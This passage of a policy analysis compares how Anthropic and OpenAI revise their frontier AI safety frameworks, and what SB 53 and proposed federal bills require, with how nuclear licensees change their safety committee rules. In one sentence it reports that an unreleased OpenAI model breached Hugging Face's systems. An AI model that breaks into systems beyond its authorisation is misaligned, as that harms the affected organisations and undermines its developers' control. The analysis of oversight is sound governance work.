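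The new policy still requires delay in some cases. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors with a "highly capable" model, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it must match them or delay. In the more likely situation, where several companies are similarly advanced and at least one is careless, Anthropic decides whether to delay. Version 3.1 added that the company may also pause in cases the policy doesn't cover, which it was already free to do.

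In exchange, outsiders get more information. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original text of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal, on finding weaknesses in Anthropic's own safeguards, had a target date of January 1, 2027, and the company recorded it as complete in October 2026. Readers can compare these goals with their earlier versions more easily than they can find an old audit interval in a superseded nuclear license.

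GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that Anthropic would still be reporting on itself, and feared that other developers would weaken their own commitments. It also thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about what it would do than to make a promise it might not keep. This is a fair point, but a firm promise gives employees and critics something definite to hold a company to. They would find it much harder to show that Anthropic had broken a policy of weighing risks against benefits.

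Some later revisions changed definitions, which can matter as much as changing safeguards. Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that its threshold for automated AI research was ambiguous. Anthropic clarified the threshold in April. It described the revision as mostly clarification but acknowledged that this part involved "some substantive changes". In July it revised the threshold again. Under the new text, the company would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools had greatly sped up research but other factors kept the overall pace of progress constant. Such changes are hard for outsiders to classify, like the "administrative improvements and clarifications" that the NRC exempted in 1999.

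Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after narrowing its definition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 securities filing in which the company based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A document published the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic could easily have waited for clearer evidence, so the decision counts against the suspicion that it narrowed the definition to avoid the consequences.

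However, those consequences are lighter than under the original policy. Crossing the threshold triggers an external review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers such a model. It also makes the commitments about competitors apply, but it does not automatically require a pause.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has revised its framework less often. The first version, published in December 2023, made a Preparedness team responsible for maintaining it. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the April 2025 changes were the first since then.

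Under OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The company must consider at least once a year whether the framework needs updating.

The Safety Advisory Group resembles a nuclear plant's onsite committee, which could advise the plant manager but not overrule them. The group's rules are much looser, however. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it, and the framework sets no quorum. OpenAI's board committee can ask for reports, but the framework has no equivalent of South Texas's 24-hour notice of disagreements, so nobody has to tell the board committee when the chief executive rejects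 the group's advice.

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its safety framework made AI self-improvement a separate category and required reports on safeguards. It also moved persuasion out of the framework and into other company policies, and gave safety drills a lower priority. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". The new version dropped the low and medium levels and allowed the release of models with high-risk capabilities if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The difference may be smaller than it appears, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Experts disagreed about the revision, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

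A new provision lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with high or critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

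These conditions do limit OpenAI, and the last should keep it from copying a careless competitor outright. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, and how far it may lower its safeguards depends on the competitor with the weakest ones. Under the NRC's 1999 rule, by contrast, nuclear licensees could use another plant's exception only if the NRC had evaluated it.

The framework was also incomplete at its highest level, "Critical." It required OpenAI to halt further development of models with Critical capabilities until the company had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's post, noted that the company had not yet specified them. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

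In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking capabilities. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, described the safeguards this required, and linked to the company's 2025 announcement of the framework.

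OpenAI therefore seems to have reached the critical level before it finished the update. It may still have followed its rule on halting development, which does not specify where the company must publish the new safeguards. At Fermi 2, by contrast, NRC staff insisted that the new text be in the quality assurance program before they would approve removing the old text from the license. The difference matters because no rule governs changes to a safeguard described only in an announcement.

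### What SB 53 and the bills in Congress would control

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the framework.

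The law also requires a framework to cover subjects such as capability thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, and how the developer will review and update the framework. It doesn't set a minimum strength for the safeguards. A company can weaken its framework and explain why, and the state can then hold it only to the weaker version.

Both companies have put their legal obligations in separate documents. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in its compliance frameworks, according to its policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a similar document that also covers the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, several executives and the Safety Advisory Group can propose changes, and the legal department manages the process. Two boards or board committees review material changes, and OpenAI publishes its reasons for them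 within 30 days.

As with relocated committee rules, a commitment's protection depends on which document contains it. OpenAI's two frameworks describe the most dangerous hacking capabilities in nearly identical words. The Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The legal framework has no such requirement at that level and allows development to continue if the company finds the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI could probably remove the halt requirement from the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, without justifying the change under SB 53.

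The legal framework is broader in other ways. It covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the European code. OpenAI had moved the related subject of persuasion out of its own framework about a year earlier. The code has brought the subject back, but OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory, so the code has not yet produced much of a safeguard.

Congress had not passed a comparable federal law by early December 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the news outlet Transformer described three main proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on prior approval and would require developers to get it before releasing an advanced model. The government would approve models, not changes to a company's framework. Such changes could still become less important, because a company that weakened its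 own rules would have to satisfy the government before each release.

Anthropic's chief executive also wants legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. He wrote that the company had already taken voluntary steps in this direction and hoped to formalize them over time.

### Comparison with the nuclear change rules

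AI developers sometimes cite nuclear power as an example of rigor. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, for instance, mentions it when discussing how hard it would be to write equally rigorous safety arguments for AI models. That discussion is about proving a system safe. The analogy between developers' framework revisions and nuclear licensees' changes to their committee rules is separate, and it fits some features better than others.

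| Feature | Committee rule in a nuclear quality assurance program | Voluntary AI framework | AI framework under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before a company weakens a rule | The NRC, or 60 days without an answer | The board at Anthropic; the chief executive at OpenAI | No outside approval |
| Legal minimum | Appendix B, which requires audits but no committee | None | A list of subjects, with no required level of safety |
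| Reporting | To the NRC | At Anthropic, publication by the effective date; at OpenAI, no set deadline | Publication and reasons within 30 days of a material change |
| Inspection | NRC inspectors | Reviewers that the company selects | No routine inspection; the attorney general can sue |
| Public challenge | Almost certainly no right to a hearing | None | None |

Prior approval would have made the most difference. Five of Anthropic's eight revisions lowered at least one commitment, so under the NRC's test for reductions, the company would have had to explain those changes to a regulator and wait for approval. It could probably have justified some of them, such as the longer evaluation interval. For version 3.0, a regulator could have asked why the company needed to give up its main commitment before the situation it feared had arisen.

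The wait would have slowed Anthropic's revisions. Anthropic issued its five versions of 2026 at intervals of 27 to 43 days, all shorter than the 60 days the NRC has to respond. Fermi 2's license amendment was still in draft after 30 months, longer than the time between the first version of Anthropic's policy and its complete rewrite. But a rule like 50.54(a) would delay only changes that weaken commitments, so the trust's new powers in version 3.2 could have taken effect immediately.

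A common legal minimum would also address Anthropic's argument about competitors. A nuclear licensee cannot use another company's lax committee as a reason for its own to meet less often, because the NRC can enforce Appendix B against both. AI developers have no equivalent shared requirement, so each can point to the others as a reason for doing less. This is probably the best argument for regulating the content of frameworks as well as their publication. A common minimum would not solve the problem of developers in countries that did not adopt it.

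The AI companies compare fairly well on reporting changes. The NRC does not have to announce a reduction in a committee commitment, whereas Anthropic publishes every version of its policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on recent policy changes. Readers' comments led to the clarification in version 3.1, but readers could comment only after the policy had taken effect, and Anthropic did not have to answer them. The NRC normally gives public notice of a nuclear license amendment before deciding on it.

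Inspection of AI companies depends largely on their cooperation. About once a year, Anthropic hires an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but this review does not assess whether its decisions were safe. The company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. They may see more of Anthropic's daily work than an NRC inspector sees of a review committee's work. However, an NRC inspector doesn't need a plant's permission to inspect it, and the agency can take enforcement action on the inspector's findings.

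The comparison is also limited because much of an AI framework concerns capability thresholds, which are closer to a reactor's operating limits than to a committee's quorum. When the NRC shortened its technical specifications, it kept the most important operating limits in the license. AI developers keep thresholds and governance rules in one document and can change both in the same way. They also have to set thresholds for capabilities that no model yet has, so they will need to correct their definitions more often than a nuclear plant needs to change its committee's meeting rules.

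The most important difference between nuclear committee rules and AI frameworks is where they came from. The committee rules began as license terms, and moving them into quality assurance programs reduced the government's control over them. The move freed licensees from an obligation they could not otherwise escape. AI frameworks began as voluntary promises, such as Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, and SB 53 later increased the government's control over them.

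If AI developers needed permission to withdraw any promise, a test for reductions could therefore lead them to publish only the minimum that the law required and keep their more ambitious plans private. The test had this effect only at the margins in the nuclear industry, where every program still had to satisfy Appendix B. Regulators could reduce this risk by applying the test only to required safeguards and letting developers revise anything else as long as they published the old and new texts together.
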